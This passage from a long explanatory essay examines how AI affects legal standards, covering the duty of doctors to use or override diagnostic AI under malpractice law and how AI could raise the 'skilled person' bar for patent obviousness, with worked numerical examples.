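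*Helling* is a weak precedent for requiring software that reads scans a hospital has already taken, even though the software might cost less per patient than the pressure test did. The pressure test gave a definite answer, but AI systems make mistakes, and each false alarm can lead to further tests with their own costs and risks. Few judges have been willing to follow the decision. Healthcare Perspectives Blog's *A New Standard of Care for Medical Liability* (2025) notes that the official comments to the newest American standard call it "anomalous".

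### The new restatement

The American Law Institute's restatement of malpractice law, which its members approved in May 2024, defines reasonable care as the care, skill and knowledge "regarded as competent among similar medical providers" in similar circumstances. Those circumstances include the current state of medical knowledge and the resources available to the provider, so a rural clinic doesn't have to have everything a teaching hospital has.

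A jury applying this definition can reject a custom. Under the comments, if prevailing practice falls short of what medical professionals themselves regard as competent, a provider cannot defend itself by showing that many others are equally deficient. The profession still sets the standard, but through its members' opinion of good care rather than their usual practice. If most radiologists believed that a competent reading included an AI check, but most hospitals had not yet bought the software, a hospital could follow custom and still lose a malpractice suit.

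Under the restatement, a doctor can use compliance with an authoritative practice guideline as evidence of good care, but a patient can't use a departure from it to establish a breach. So a medical society that recommended an AI system would protect the doctors who used it without automatically exposing the others to liability. A patient suing a doctor who didn't use the system would normally still need an expert witness to say that competent doctors use it.

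The restatement does not bind a court until the court's state adopts it. A medical journal abstract reproduced in the American Law Institute's *A New Legal Standard for Medical Malpractice* (2025) predicts that states will adopt the restatement at different times and to different degrees, and warns doctors that many courts will continue to rely heavily on prevailing practice for now.

### From forbidden to required

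Under any of these tests, doctors need a system they may lawfully use. In Britain and the European Union, most diagnostic AI must pass a regulatory review, and Berz considers the use of an unapproved device strong evidence of negligence. Patients must also know when AI plays a meaningful part in their diagnosis or treatment, and doctors may have to warn patients in groups for which the system is known to perform worse. The tests differ in what they require once these conditions are met.

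| Test | Few doctors use the AI | Doctors are divided | Nearly all use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Custom | Using it is risky | Either choice may be defensible | Not using it is risky |
| *Bolam* and *Bolitho* | Allowed if a responsible body of opinion accepts it | Both choices allowed if each has a logical basis | Not using it needs a responsible body that still defends that choice |
| Restatement | Allowed if peers regard it as competent | Depends on the expert evidence | Probably required where it is available |
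| *Helling* | Required if cheap, harmless and reliable | Same | Same |

An example shows why custom first discourages a better tool and later compels it. Suppose that an AI gives the right diagnosis in 90 percent of cases and a doctor does in 80 percent. There are only two possible answers, and the errors are independent, meaning that the AI is no more likely to be wrong on a case the doctor gets wrong. Out of 1,000 patients, the results would be:

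| | Doctor right | Doctor wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **AI right** | 720 | 180 |
| **AI wrong** | 80 | 20 |

A doctor who is the first in the profession to follow the AI misdiagnoses 100 patients instead of 200. But the doctor would have diagnosed 80 of those 100 correctly without the AI, and those 80 patients can bring claims over the departure from custom. A colleague who ignores the AI misdiagnoses 200 patients but faces no claims if the care was otherwise ordinary.

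Then suppose that using the AI becomes customary. The doctor who follows it is now safe from liability, while the colleague faces up to 180 claims from patients whom the AI would have diagnosed correctly. The doctors and the AI are as accurate as before. Real numbers would be smaller because many misdiagnoses do no harm. Some American courts also protect treatments that a respectable minority of doctors supports, which reduces the legal risk for early adopters.

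A new technology can quickly become part of the standard of care. Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau (2019), in *When AIs Outperform Doctors*, trace how X-rays became compulsory. In 1910 a Washington court declined to find a doctor negligent for not taking one, after testimony that doctors used them only "as a matter of extreme care". By 1928 an Oregon court accepted that failing to X-ray an injured eye could be enough to make a case for negligence. Automated defibrillators became the standard of care for first responders in 1988, only about a decade after the first clinical articles about them.

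Courts can also start to require a technology too early. Initial studies suggested that electronic monitoring of a baby's heartbeat during labor would halve deaths in labor, cerebral palsy and intellectual disability. Later studies undermined those predictions, but by then monitoring was routine, and malpractice verdicts continued. A rule that follows custom gives doctors little protection when they abandon a technology that proves disappointing or are the first to adopt a good one.

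### Losing the people who can check the machine

Froomkin and colleagues, two law professors and a computer scientist, predicted that malpractice law would require AI for some kinds of diagnosis once it was demonstrably better than doctors. The system would have to make significantly fewer errors of one kind, such as missed tumors, without making more of the other kind, such as false alarms. They expected states with a reasonable-care standard to require it first. States that judge doctors by customary practice would follow later, but would then put just as much pressure on the remaining doctors to use it. Software would also spread faster than earlier medical machines, because a clinic can send a scan to a remote computer without buying new equipment.

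They feared that a hospital, after at first paying for both the AI and a doctor to check it, would save money by giving each doctor more cases to review, until the checks became cursory. A doctor who disagreed with the AI would run a serious legal risk, since the AI would have the better record. Eventually the AI alone might perform as well as the AI and doctor together, and the hospital could stop using the doctor. Fewer people would train as radiologists, and the skill needed to notice a machine's mistakes would fade.

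The loss of expert doctors would matter most when a diagnostic system needed retraining. Systems of the kind Froomkin and colleagues describe learn from scans that expert doctors have labeled. If a hospital buys a sharper scanner, a radiologist could probably read the new images at once, but the software would need thousands of newly labeled examples because the images differ from its training data. The old system could supply some of the labels if patients were scanned on both machines, but with CT, that would expose many people to extra radiation. If few radiologists remained, nobody else could do the labeling.

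A second problem would arise if AI also chose the treatment. If the system always recommended a drug for a certain cancer, hospitals would collect no new results for radiation, so they could never learn that it worked better for some patients. The system's record might look excellent because no one had tried the alternative.

To prevent this, Froomkin and colleagues would define the standard of care as an AI system plus meaningful review by a human doctor, even after the machine alone did as well. They rejected several weaker measures. Exempting doctors from any duty to use AI would deprive patients of better diagnoses and would not stop hospitals from replacing doctors to save money. Protecting doctors who overrule the machine, unless they are grossly negligent, would encourage them to overrule it too often. Froomkin and colleagues admitted that their rule would be expensive and that some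 patients might be unable to afford the combined care.

A commentary on an early draft, published by the research group Equitable Growth, doubted that there was a problem. It argued that hospitals can't remove doctors from the process because doctors decide afterward whether a diagnosis was correct. This argument is good for false alarms, which a surgeon discovers on finding no tumor, but weaker for missed cancers, which may take years to appear. Froomkin and colleagues had also noted that linking scans to later outcomes is slow and laborious.

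The remedy also produces less of the information it is meant to protect as the AI improves. In the example of 1,000 patients, a careful reviewer can correct the AI at most 80 times. If the AI's accuracy rose to 99 percent, the maximum would fall to eight, and a reviewer who saw the AI's answer first and feared being sued might correct it even less often. A hospital might learn more by having doctors diagnose a random sample of patients before seeing the AI's answer. The doctors would keep practicing diagnosis, and their judgments would be independent of the AI's. This would cost far less than having doctors review every case, but most patients would be diagnosed by the AI alone.

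### The evidence from 2025 and 2026

Froomkin and colleagues assumed that AI would become demonstrably superior. The most striking results so far come from written cases. The legal commentary site CAFE reports that Microsoft's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, correctly diagnosed 80 percent of 56 cases, compared with 20 percent for physicians. Berz cites the system's best result, 85 percent.

The *New England Journal of Medicine* published these cases because they were hard. Most patients in an ordinary clinic have something common or nothing serious, so the test provides little evidence of how often the system would order needless investigations for them. Microsoft's physicians also had to work without the colleagues and reference books they would normally consult. The comparison is good evidence that the system can solve difficult cases, but a jury that heard "80 percent against 20" would be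 badly misled about everyday medicine.

Zöller and colleagues, whose 2025 study Berz cites, used a broader set of more than 2,100 realistic case descriptions and 40,000 diagnoses. Groups of AI systems were more accurate than 85 percent of the doctors. Groups that combined doctors and AI did better than either alone, because doctors and AI made different mistakes. That supports keeping a human involved, at least for now. But combining separate diagnoses is easier in a study than in a clinic, where a doctor may see the AI's answer first. Berz notes that people who use AI as an adviser can become less vigilant about its errors.

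Systems built from hospital records have shown more worrying failures. In stress tests by Pias and colleagues (2025), widely used types of model missed up to two thirds of critical injuries and responded poorly to abnormal vital signs. These models predict which patients are deteriorating rather than diagnose written cases, so the result doesn't contradict Microsoft's, but it shows why a court should ask for evidence about the particular system and task.

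England's National Health Service uses AI in clinics to help read stroke scans and prostate MRI, and is piloting it in lung cancer detection. This adoption isn't evidence that AI improves patients' health, though Berz treats it as proof that AI in the health service is no longer experimental. The most useful evidence for a legal duty to use AI would come from comparing, over time, the health of patients whose doctors had an AI system with that of similar patients whose doctors did not.

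### Why a better average may not create a duty

Berz doesn't think that greater accuracy alone can create a duty to use AI. She proposes three conditions for such a duty: a regulator has approved the system, an authoritative body has endorsed it, and the doctor has enough information about how it works and where it fails. In England, the endorsement could come from a medical royal college or from the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which assesses whether treatments and technologies are effective and worth their cost.

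Once a system met all three conditions, Berz would expect doctors to use it or explain why they hadn't. Good explanations would include that the system was unavailable, the patient was unlike those it was designed for, or the patient had refused, but not general unease about computers.

One of Berz's arguments for these conditions is that an AI that outperforms the average doctor may not outperform the particular doctor being sued. Developers rarely report how their systems compare with specialists of different ability. Another argument is that good average performance can hide worse care for people with rare medical conditions or for racial minorities whom the training data underrepresent. Berz adds that courts can't sensibly weigh a machine's costs and benefits without knowing how likely it is to fail for a given patient.

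These are good reasons to demand better evidence, but they don't all favor not using the AI. Suppose the AI is right 90 percent of the time overall, but only 60 percent of the time for a group of 100 among the 1,000 patients. A doctor who is right 80 percent of the time for every group should ignore the AI for those 100 patients and follow it for the rest. That gives about 920 correct diagnoses, compared with 900 from always following the AI and 800 from never using it. The hidden weakness therefore creates a duty to find out which patients the AI diagnoses poorly.

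Berz adds that a doctor has a duty to follow a particular output only if the doctor can understand, in clinical terms, why the system produced it. "Malignancy risk: 0.72" would not be enough on its own. A useful display might also show that the estimate was based mainly on the lesion's size and growth, how uncertain it was, and whether the patient differed from those in the training data.

The requirement of an explanation is the most debatable part of the framework. Berz acknowledges that doctors rely on many drugs without knowing the details of the trials, because they trust that the drugs met clear standards. If equally rigorous trials showed that patients did better when doctors followed unexplained AI outputs, it would be hard to tell an injured patient that the missing explanation excused the doctor for ignoring the output. Berz replies that current approval of AI offers no such assurance.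 That is a reason to require an explanation today, but it weakens as testing improves. Explanations can also mislead or overwhelm readers, a risk Berz accepts.

Her framework also leaves out generative AI, the technology behind chatbots. MAI-DxO is built on generative language models, so the proposed rules would not cover the most impressive system in the debate.

Berz disagrees with Froomkin and colleagues less than their conclusions suggest. Froomkin and colleagues describe what American courts would do after the machine had been proved better, while Berz asks who should decide under English law whether the proof is good enough. Endorsement by NICE would probably speed up a change that custom would make slowly. Berz expects that widespread use could eventually replace formal endorsement, after which *Bolam* would apply in the usual way and a doctor who departed from the AI's output would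 have to justify doing so.

### When the doctor and the machine disagree

The table of 1,000 patients shows what a doctor risks by overriding an AI. The two disagree in 180 + 80 = 260 cases, or 26 percent. The AI is right in 180 of them:

180 ÷ 260 = 69 percent

A doctor who knows only the two accuracy rates should therefore follow the AI. Always overriding it would introduce 180 mistakes and prevent 80. But the doctor is right in 31 percent of disagreements, so a rule that treated every override as negligent would penalize many sound judgments.

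The odds that the doctor is right in a disagreement with the machine depend on the doctor's own ability. A doctor who is right 92 percent of the time, compared with the machine's 90, is right in 56 percent of their disagreements. The same calculation applies to a type of case that an otherwise average doctor knows especially well. The relevant comparison is between the doctor's accuracy and the machine's on similar cases, and a doctor can feel confident without being more accurate.

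A doctor should be more hesitant to overrule the AI when people and machines tend to make the same mistakes. The AI gets 100 more answers right per 1,000 patients than the doctor does, and that lead can come only from cases on which they disagree. When they disagree less often, the AI is therefore right in a larger share of the disagreements. Suppose that 80 patients, instead of 20, are so difficult that both get them wrong. The AI alone is then right for 120 patients and the doctor alone for 20, so they disagree in 14 percent of cases and the AI is right in 86 percent of those. If they never made the same mistake, the AI would still be right in two thirds of their disagreements.

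When there are many possible diagnoses, the AI and the doctor may also give different wrong answers. If their wrong answers never matched, they would disagree in 280 cases. The AI would be right in 64 percent of those, the doctor in 29 percent, and neither in 7 percent.

Doctors have a better reason to override a machine when they have information it lacks. Froomkin and colleagues describe a neural network that predicted which pneumonia patients were likely to die. It classed patients with asthma as low risk and so suitable for treatment at home. The asthma patients in the hospital records had done well because doctors had sent them straight to intensive care. The network was generally more accurate than the older methods, but any doctor who knew why those patients had survived would have been right to overrule it.

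Courts see a skewed sample of these decisions, because a patient harmed by a mistaken override has a reason to sue and a patient whose doctor correctly overrode the machine does not. With hindsight the machine's answer is known to be right, so it is easy to argue that following it would have avoided the harm. It is harder to determine whether the doctor had a good reason to override it at the time. The 69 percent figure can't settle that, because it describes all disagreements and not the one before the court.

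A second opinion can reduce the risk, and Berz suggests getting one for high-stakes disputes such as those in cancer care. If a second doctor who is also right 80 percent of the time independently decided the 260 disagreements, that doctor would get 208 right. Adding the 720 cases in which the first doctor and the AI were both right gives 928 correct diagnoses, more than the AI would get alone. This would require 260 extra consultations, and the benefit shrinks if the two doctors tend to make the same mistakes.

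### When following the machine is careless

A doctor can also be negligent for trusting AI too much. Berz imagines a system for detecting early brain tumors that misses one. The doctor orders no further tests, and the patient suffers irreversible harm. If NICE had endorsed the system, relying on it would normally be reasonable. It might not be if the manual warned against using the system for such patients, if the system's explanation contradicted its answer, or if the patient's other symptoms pointed to a tumor. The case for checking an unexplained result by conventional methods is stronger when the possible harm is more serious.

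Positive results also need careful interpretation. Berz gives the example of a mammogram for women with no symptoms, 1 percent of whom have breast cancer. The test detects 90 percent of cancers and gives a false alarm for 9 percent of healthy women. Out of 1,000 women, nine with cancer and about 89 without it test positive, so a woman with a positive result has only about a 9 percent chance of having cancer. Doctors often guess 90 percent. They could easily make the same mistake with an AI that has an impressive detection rate, and a doctor who operated because of that rate alone would have trouble defending the decision.

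Good records would help in both kinds of case. In *Keefe*, an English case about noise on ships, the employer had failed to take required noise measurements, so the court gave more weight to the injured worker's evidence. Berz thinks courts could treat a hospital the same way if it failed to record what its AI advised and how the doctor responded. The EU's AI Act requires organizations that use high-risk systems to keep automatic logs for at least six months, which may be too short for a patient who discovers a missed tumor years later.

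### The present position, and other professions

Berz cites no case in which a court has found a doctor negligent for failing to use AI, and concludes that doctors currently have no general duty to follow its recommendations. The closest English authorities are older decisions about diagnostic tests and clinical guidelines. NICE has published guidance on AI software that helps doctors interpret stroke scans. A doctor who departs from such a guideline without explanation risks being found negligent, so a firm NICE recommendation to use a system would nearly create a duty to use it. In American states that follow the restatement, the same recommendation would mainly help the defense.

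American lawyers are in a similar position to doctors under the old custom rule. Peters quotes an earlier restatement that defines the ordinary standard of care for lawyers by normal professional practice and describes this as generally true of all professions. The new malpractice restatement covers only medicine, so a lawyer who avoids AI may be safe until most colleagues use it, and at risk soon afterward.

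In 1985, the Arizona Supreme Court explained that doctors may set their own standard of care because courts trust them to put public safety before profit, but that automotive engineers may not set theirs. A court could therefore require an engineer to use a better design tool before the industry had adopted it.

Aviation has used capable machines for longer than medicine has. According to a 1983 article that Froomkin and colleagues quote, a court may infer negligence if a pilot switches from autopilot to manual control in a crisis. But US regulations make the pilot in command the final authority over the aircraft. Whether autopilots have eroded pilots' skills is still disputed.

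## The skilled person in patent law

To get a patent, an inventor has to do better than the skilled person, whereas a doctor only has to be as good as the competent doctor. The more ability an examiner attributes to the skilled person, the more inventions look obvious and the fewer applicants get patents. Each side in a patent dispute therefore argues for the skill level that helps its case. In *Mobil v. Amoco* (1991), a case about catalysts for refining petroleum, the patent owner's expert gave the skilled person a bachelor's degree and two or three years' experience, while the challenger's expert proposed a doctorate and several years. The court settled on a master's degree. In *Everything Is Obvious*, Abbott (2019) considers how such a case would turn out if the skilled person also had a machine that could invent.

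### How an examiner tests for obviousness

The skilled person in US patent law began as the "ordinary mechanic" of *Hotchkiss v. Greenwood* (1851). The Supreme Court struck down a patent on making doorknobs from clay or porcelain instead of wood or metal, because the change took no more skill than an ordinary mechanic in the business had. By 1941 the Court required a "flash of creative genius", a test that critics found vague and that made patents much harder to get. Congress replaced it in 1952 with section 103 of the Patent Act. Under the current version, an applicant can't have a patent if the invention as a whole would have been obvious to the skilled person before the filing date. How the inventor arrived at the invention can't count against the patent.

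Congress left "obvious" undefined. In *Graham v. John Deere* (1966), the Supreme Court required four findings, which a US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) notice in the Federal Register (2024) lists:

1. what the prior art contains
2. how the invention differs from it
3. how much skill an ordinary worker in the field has
4. any objective evidence, such as commercial success, a long-felt need or the failures of others.

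For the first finding, examiners can use only "analogous" art, which means documents from the inventor's own field or reasonably pertinent to the inventor's problem. The law has always presumed that the skilled person knows all of this art, which no real worker does, but has only an ordinary ability to reason from it.

The level of skill depends on the field. Courts look at the problems workers face, earlier solutions, the pace of innovation, the sophistication of the technology and the workers' education. In a case about fly wraps for horses' legs, the skilled person had some schooling and no special training. In a chemical case, the skilled person was an organic chemist with a PhD.

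Most disputes are about the step from these findings to a conclusion. Many inventions combine parts that already existed, so a challenger normally has to show that the skilled person would have had a motivation to combine them and a reasonable expectation of success. In *Flash of Inspiration* (2026), Henry Perritt, an emeritus law professor who holds fifteen patents, compares the expectation of success to a rule from another part of patent law, under which a reader must be able to make an invention work without undue experimentation.

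The Federal Circuit, the appeals court for patent cases, used to require that the motivation to combine earlier work appear in the prior art. This protected inventors from hindsight, since almost any invention is easy to assemble from old documents once someone has read the application. The Supreme Court found the rule too rigid in *KSR v. Teleflex* (2007). It described the skilled person as "a person of ordinary creativity, not an automaton", who can often fit several patents together like pieces of a puzzle. An invention can also be unpatentable because it was obvious to try, meaning that the skilled person had a finite number of identified, predictable options. The Federal Circuit had earlier described the skilled person, though, as someone who follows conventional wisdom and doesn't set out to innovate. The skilled person therefore has some creativity but less than an inventor, and courts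 have no scale for measuring how much creativity either one has.

The inventive-step requirement in Article 56 of the European Patent Convention uses the same imagined figure. The examiner usually picks the closest piece of prior art, identifies the technical problem the invention solves compared with it, and considers whether the skilled person would have solved the problem that way, not just whether they could have. In fields where researchers normally work in groups, the skilled person can be a team. Under the European Patent Office's guidelines, the skilled person also has the means for routine experiments that are normal in the field, so AI tools could become part of the European test as they become ordinary laboratory equipment.

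### One catalyst, judged three ways

Abbott imagines a refinery catalyst closely related to one that chemists already use to make ammonia. This version adds some invented details. A refinery's catalyst keeps clogging with carbon, and an inventor prevents this by mixing in a certain metal oxide. Two old documents contain all the parts of the invention. A refinery paper describes the catalyst and the clogging, and a fertilizer company's patent covers the oxide, which ammonia makers add for a different reason, to stop metal particles from fusing together. A chemist trying oxides at random would have 400 to choose from, and each test takes three days.

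| | Skilled person without AI | With AI search | With an inventive machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would consult the ammonia patent? | No, it concerns another field and another problem | Yes, among 20 documents on catalyst additives | Possibly, but may not need it |
| Has a reason to add the oxide? | No | Perhaps, if a chemist could connect fusing with clogging | Yes, the machine recommends it |
| Expects it to work? | No, testing 400 oxides would take 1,200 days | Unclear, though testing 20 would take only 60 days | Yes, a reliable simulation ranks it first overnight |
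| Result | Patent | Depends on the expert evidence | No patent |

The inventor does the same work in every column, and only the reference human changes. Abbott calls a machine inventive if its contribution would make a person an inventor. In the last column, an ordinary refinery chemist describes the clogging, asks for a remedy and gets the invention.

The law already presumes that the skilled person knows all analogous art, so an AI search tool that finds those documents faster doesn't change the standard. The standard would change if examiners started to treat the ammonia patent as analogous. Courts confined the skilled person to nearby fields because real workers specialize. AI systems don't specialize in the same way, and both Abbott and Perritt expect the limit to weaken. Abbott would modify or abolish it once inventive machines are common.

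The examiner would still need a reason to combine the two documents, and Perritt points out that anyone can now ask an AI system for one. In June 2025 he tried this with two of his own patents that he considered completely unrelated, one for a radio transceiver and one for a drone that exercises pets. Neither ChatGPT nor Claude found a motivation to combine them. When he paired the pet drone with his patent for a drone that herds cattle, Claude found a clear motivation.

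Those answers are sensible, but the test was easy because Perritt had already chosen the pairs. Ten million documents form about 50 trillion possible pairs, and a researcher has to find the right one before anybody can explain why it makes sense. An AI system that sees only the chosen pair may give a convincing reason for a combination that no chemist would have looked for. The Federal Circuit was trying to avoid this hindsight problem before *KSR*.

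### Abbott's inventive machine standard

Suppose every refinery has the machine in the last column, but examiners keep judging by the first. Each company could then patent whatever its machine produced overnight. Competitors would have to find those patents, work out whether they were valid and negotiate licenses, all for inventions that the public would have had anyway. Abbott's answer is to raise the skilled person's ability in stages:

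- Courts should now add a sixth factor, "technologies used by active workers", to the five they use for the level of skill.
- When inventive machines become the standard means of research in a field, or on a particular kind of problem, the skilled person there should be an inventive machine.
- If AI comes to match people at every intellectual task, the machine should become the skilled person in all fields.

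An examiner at the second stage could instead imagine a person using an inventive machine. Abbott thinks this might be easier to administer and would give the same result. He prefers to use the machine alone as the standard because that makes clear whether the person or the machine is doing the inventing.

The examiner also has to know when a field has reached the second stage. Abbott would make applicants disclose when a machine has done an inventor's share of the work. The patent office could then count these disclosures in each class of technology to see whether people or machines were producing most of the inventions. Applicants would have a reason to hide a machine's role, since each disclosure would bring the higher standard closer for their whole field. They must already name every human inventor and can lose the patent if they leave one out, and a rule about machines would probably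 need a similar penalty.

The standard would rise with each new generation of machines. An applicant would need an unusual insight, a better machine than everyone else's or, most likely, data that nobody else had. Abbott accepts that every invention might one day be obvious to a commonly used computer, in which case patent offices would have to stop granting patents unless the criteria changed.

He doesn't regard this as a disaster, because people need less encouragement to invent when inventing is cheap. His main exception is medicine. He cites an industry estimate that a new drug costs about $2.2 billion and takes eight years to get approved, largely because of clinical trials. Even if a machine could design the molecule overnight, someone would still have to pay for those trials. But governments can reward that work without patents. In the United States, for example, new biologic drugs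 already get 12 years without competition from close copies.

### Asking a machine to repeat the invention

Imagining what a machine would find obvious is even harder than imagining what a chemist would. Abbott therefore suggests a reproducibility test, which asks whether a standard machine could produce the invention from the prior art with reasonable effort. He considers it more practical to have an expert on the machine testify about this than to run the machine. If the machine is run, he suggests giving it all the public data and perhaps a day.

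A test run sounds more objective than an expert's opinion, and on some points it would be. But the time limit does a lot of the work. Suppose that each run of a machine has a 1 in 100 chance of producing the catalyst. After 100 runs the chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 63 percent

and after 500 it is over 99 percent. The same invention would be nonobvious to an office that could afford one run and obvious to an office that could afford 500. Abbott sees the need for a limit and would base it on how researchers in the field actually use such machines. The office would also have to ignore lucky guesses. A machine that listed all 400 oxides without ranking them would have "produced" the right one, but it would have told the chemist nothing.

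The wording of the request can reintroduce hindsight. "Stop this catalyst from clogging" is a fair request if refiners already knew about the clogging, but "Find an additive from ammonia production that stops the clogging" reveals part of the answer. Some inventors contribute mainly by noticing a problem that everyone else had overlooked, and any request that states the problem reveals their contribution. Abbott recognizes that formulating the problem can take skill, and that a person who does so might qualify as an inventor.

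The machine must also have no access to anything that appeared after the filing date. A current model may have been trained on the patent in dispute, along with articles praising it, and could repeat it. Courts often judge a patent many years after filing, so the office would have to preserve old models and the data they used. In one of Perritt's tests, Claude classified a patent as obvious by relying on a document that had a later filing date than the invention and so wasn't prior art.

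If a machine replaces the skilled person as the standard, someone has to choose which machine. In Abbott's example, Google's DeepMind has 35 percent of the market for catalyst research and IBM's Watson has 20 percent. If the market leader is the standard, its inventions are more likely to look obvious than those of its smaller rivals. Abbott would use both machines and refuse a patent only if the invention was obvious to both, so that a company whose machine outperformed a competitor's could still get a patent.

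The number of patent applications refused depends heavily on whether one machine or every machine must be able to reproduce an invention. Suppose one machine can reproduce 60 of every 100 inventions, another can reproduce 50, and their successes are independent. The patent office refuses 80 applications if either machine's success is enough, but 30 if both must succeed. If a third machine that reproduces only 20 must also succeed, refusals fall to six. Abbott anticipates that a poor machine could lower the standard and suggests including only machines above some market share, though he admits that any cutoff would be arbitrary.

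The cost of test runs is a simpler objection. A patent office that spent $1,000 on computing for each of 500,000 applications would spend $500 million a year. It would make more sense to run such tests only on valuable patents challenged in court, where the parties could pay.

Unequal access is harder to deal with. A small company might spend two years finding the oxide by hand and then be refused a patent because larger rivals' machines could have found it overnight. If those rivals would soon have asked their machines about clogging, the public gains little from the patent and the refusal makes sense. But a machine may be able to answer a question that nobody was going to ask. Abbott's threshold helps because a machine has to be standard in the field before it becomes the skilled person. Unequal access is also less of a problem with chatbots, which anyone with a phone can use, than with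 a specialized system that three oil companies own.

Large companies could have another advantage under this standard. Abbott describes a health insurer that finds a new use for an old drug by giving its machine the private records of millions of members. A standard machine without those records couldn't repeat the discovery, so the insurer could get a patent. The law already rewards people who collect new data, and Abbott expects private data to matter less as machines improve. Until then, companies with the largest databases would find it easiest to get patents.

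To avoid such complications, courts could rely more on the fourth *Graham* finding, objective evidence. Abbott suggests considering how much an invention cost to develop and how likely it seemed to succeed beforehand. The oxide would then deserve a patent if finding it took 1,200 days of uncertain work, but not if it took one night. Courts would not have to imagine what would be obvious to a machine. However, a slow researcher would look more deserving than a fast one unless the court used the typical cost in the field, which again depends on who has which machine.

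### Critics who would keep the present test

Connor Romm, whose 2021 article Perritt discusses, thinks existing law can handle AI without a new standard. In Romm's view, once AI is common in an industry, the skilled person there uses it like any other widely available technology. Romm opposes requiring applicants to disclose their use of AI, arguing that the requirement would distort the patent system. In 2024 Kenny Truong also argued for treating AI as the skilled person's tool, and rejected the inventive machine standard because AI could not yet innovate without human involvement.

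Romm and Truong are closer to Abbott than they appear. Abbott's sixth factor does what Romm says the law already does. When a court updates the skilled person's equipment, it does what Learned Hand did with the tug owner's radio. The disagreement begins when the tool itself does the inventing. A court could then say that the skilled person by definition doesn't innovate and so can't own such a tool. Abbott replies that an activity stops being inventive when every ordinary worker can do it. That seems right, because otherwise the standard would stop rising just when inventing became easiest. Truong's objection is about what machines could do in 2024, and it would no longer apply in any field where they didn't need much human help.

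When the USPTO first asked the public about AI in 2019, some respondents argued that AI shouldn't affect the skilled person at all because a machine isn't a "person". On that reading, a court might need a new statute to treat the machine itself as the skilled person, but the skilled person could still be a human who uses one. Other respondents warned that AI had not reached every field, which is a good reason to decide field by field, as Abbott proposes.

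Haque (2024) proposes working within *KSR* by adjusting the skilled person's "ordinary creativity" to account for generative AI, partly to protect public access to creative tools. This approach doesn't require choosing a particular AI system. But examiners would have to decide how much more creative the ordinary worker has become, and they had no way to measure creativity even before generative AI.

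### Perritt's flashes of insight

Perritt agrees with Abbott that AI will make many more inventions obvious, but he thinks those that come from a flash of insight will remain non-obvious. He distinguishes two ways of inventing. Thomas Edison set teams of young men to try everything until something worked. Nikola Tesla said that the idea for an alternating-current motor came to him in a vision while he was walking in a Budapest park in 1882. Machines can experiment endlessly, so Perritt expects them to make almost anything invented Edison's way obvious. He argues that they can't have flashes of insight, because they learn from what people have written and a true flash concerns something nobody has written about.

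Perritt acknowledges that this looks like the "flash of creative genius" that Congress rejected in 1952, but replies that he isn't proposing the flash as evidence. The examiner would still look only at the result but couldn't trace a path to it from the prior art, so the patent would survive.

That reply avoids the conflict with section 103 but makes the flash irrelevant to whether an invention is obvious. If an examiner finds no path to the invention, it is nonobvious even if the inventor found it by trying 10,000 things. The patent fails if a machine does find a path, even if the idea came to the inventor on a walk in the park. Perritt says that a trivial flash produces an obvious invention. His argument is therefore a prediction about what machines will fail to find, which can be checked.

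A mathematical result from 2026 counts against this one. According to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem in algebra, a map built from polynomials can be undone by another polynomial map if a quantity called the Jacobian determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere. By July 2026, a counterexample found with Anthropic's AI model Fable had shown that this is false in three or more dimensions. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao noted that the example is extremely quick to verify and was highly unlikely to be found by brute force. So it was not in the written record, and Edison's method probably would not have produced it.

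The result doesn't prove that Fable had a flash of insight in whatever sense Tesla did. People may have supplied part of the idea, and there are many methods between blind trial and sudden vision, such as a search narrowed by good theory. But those methods are a problem for Perritt, whose argument requires machines to be limited to recorded patterns and exhaustive trials. One of his own examples also involves such a method. William Shockley wrote in his notebook that a semiconductor amplifier had "today occurred to me", but Perritt says Shockley predicted the behavior of his later junction transistor mathematically before building it. A machine might have followed the mathematics without the moment of inspiration.

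Mathematics suits machines because they can check an answer entirely on a computer, whereas a catalyst has to work in a refinery. This need for physical testing limits machines for a different reason from the one Perritt gives, and how much it limits them depends on how good simulations and automated laboratories become.

Perritt also describes how he worked with four AI systems to develop a drone that protects farm animals from predators. He identifies several possible flashes of insight. One was to detect whatever doesn't belong to the flock instead of trying to recognize foxes and wolves. An AI system might well have proposed this, because looking for the item that doesn't fit is a standard machine learning technique called anomaly detection. Another was to rely on body heat. The AI systems recommended that, although Perritt's request had already mentioned infrared sensors. Even with his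 full account, it is hard to tell which insights were his and which came from the AI systems, and an examiner would have only the finished application.

Perritt's argument is more convincing if it is limited to protecting inventions that depend on a new observation, whether the observation came suddenly or after years of work. Alexander Fleming, another of his examples, noticed mold in a contaminated dish. Reasoning from the prior art could not have revealed what was in that dish, so a machine with only public documents couldn't have reproduced the discovery. Abbott reaches almost the same conclusion with his exception for private data.

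### What the patent office has decided

The USPTO has asked about AI and the skilled person many times without adopting a rule. After the 2019 consultation, panelists told it in 2022 that the availability of AI would raise the level of skill. In comments the following year, some respondents wanted to treat any contribution from AI as automatically obvious, or at least to presume that it was. Others said that using AI shouldn't make an invention more likely to be obvious. When the USPTO updated its general guidance on obviousness in February 2024, it said in a footnote that the update didn't address the effect of AI.

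On April 30, 2024, the office published a request for comments with 15 questions, including whether the skilled person has to be human, how examiners should determine which AI tools are in common use, and whether the limit to analogous art still makes sense. The office also asked about text that AI systems generate in huge quantities and that no human has read. If such text counts as prior art, the law would presume that the skilled person knows it, so a company could in theory block its rivals' patents by publishing millions of machine-written ideas.

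The office held a listening session that July, but two years after the request it was still only monitoring the subject. At a webinar on April 29, 2026, an official said possible topics for future guidance included the abilities of a skilled person with AI tools and the disclosure of AI tools that inventors use, according to Snell & Wilmer's *Inside the USPTO's AI Rollout* (2026).

The US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) did settle how its examiners should handle a related question, which is who counts as the inventor when AI is used. US courts have held since *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022) that only a human can be an inventor. The office's guidance of November 28, 2025 treats AI systems as tools, like laboratory equipment, and examiners will not question who invented something unless the applicant names an AI system as an inventor. The 2024 guidance it replaced required examiners to consider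 whether the person had contributed significantly to an invention made with AI. IPWatchdog's *The USPTO’s AI Agenda* (2026) notes that the new guidance binds examiners but not courts, and that the Federal Circuit has yet to decide how much a person must conceive when AI does most of the analysis.

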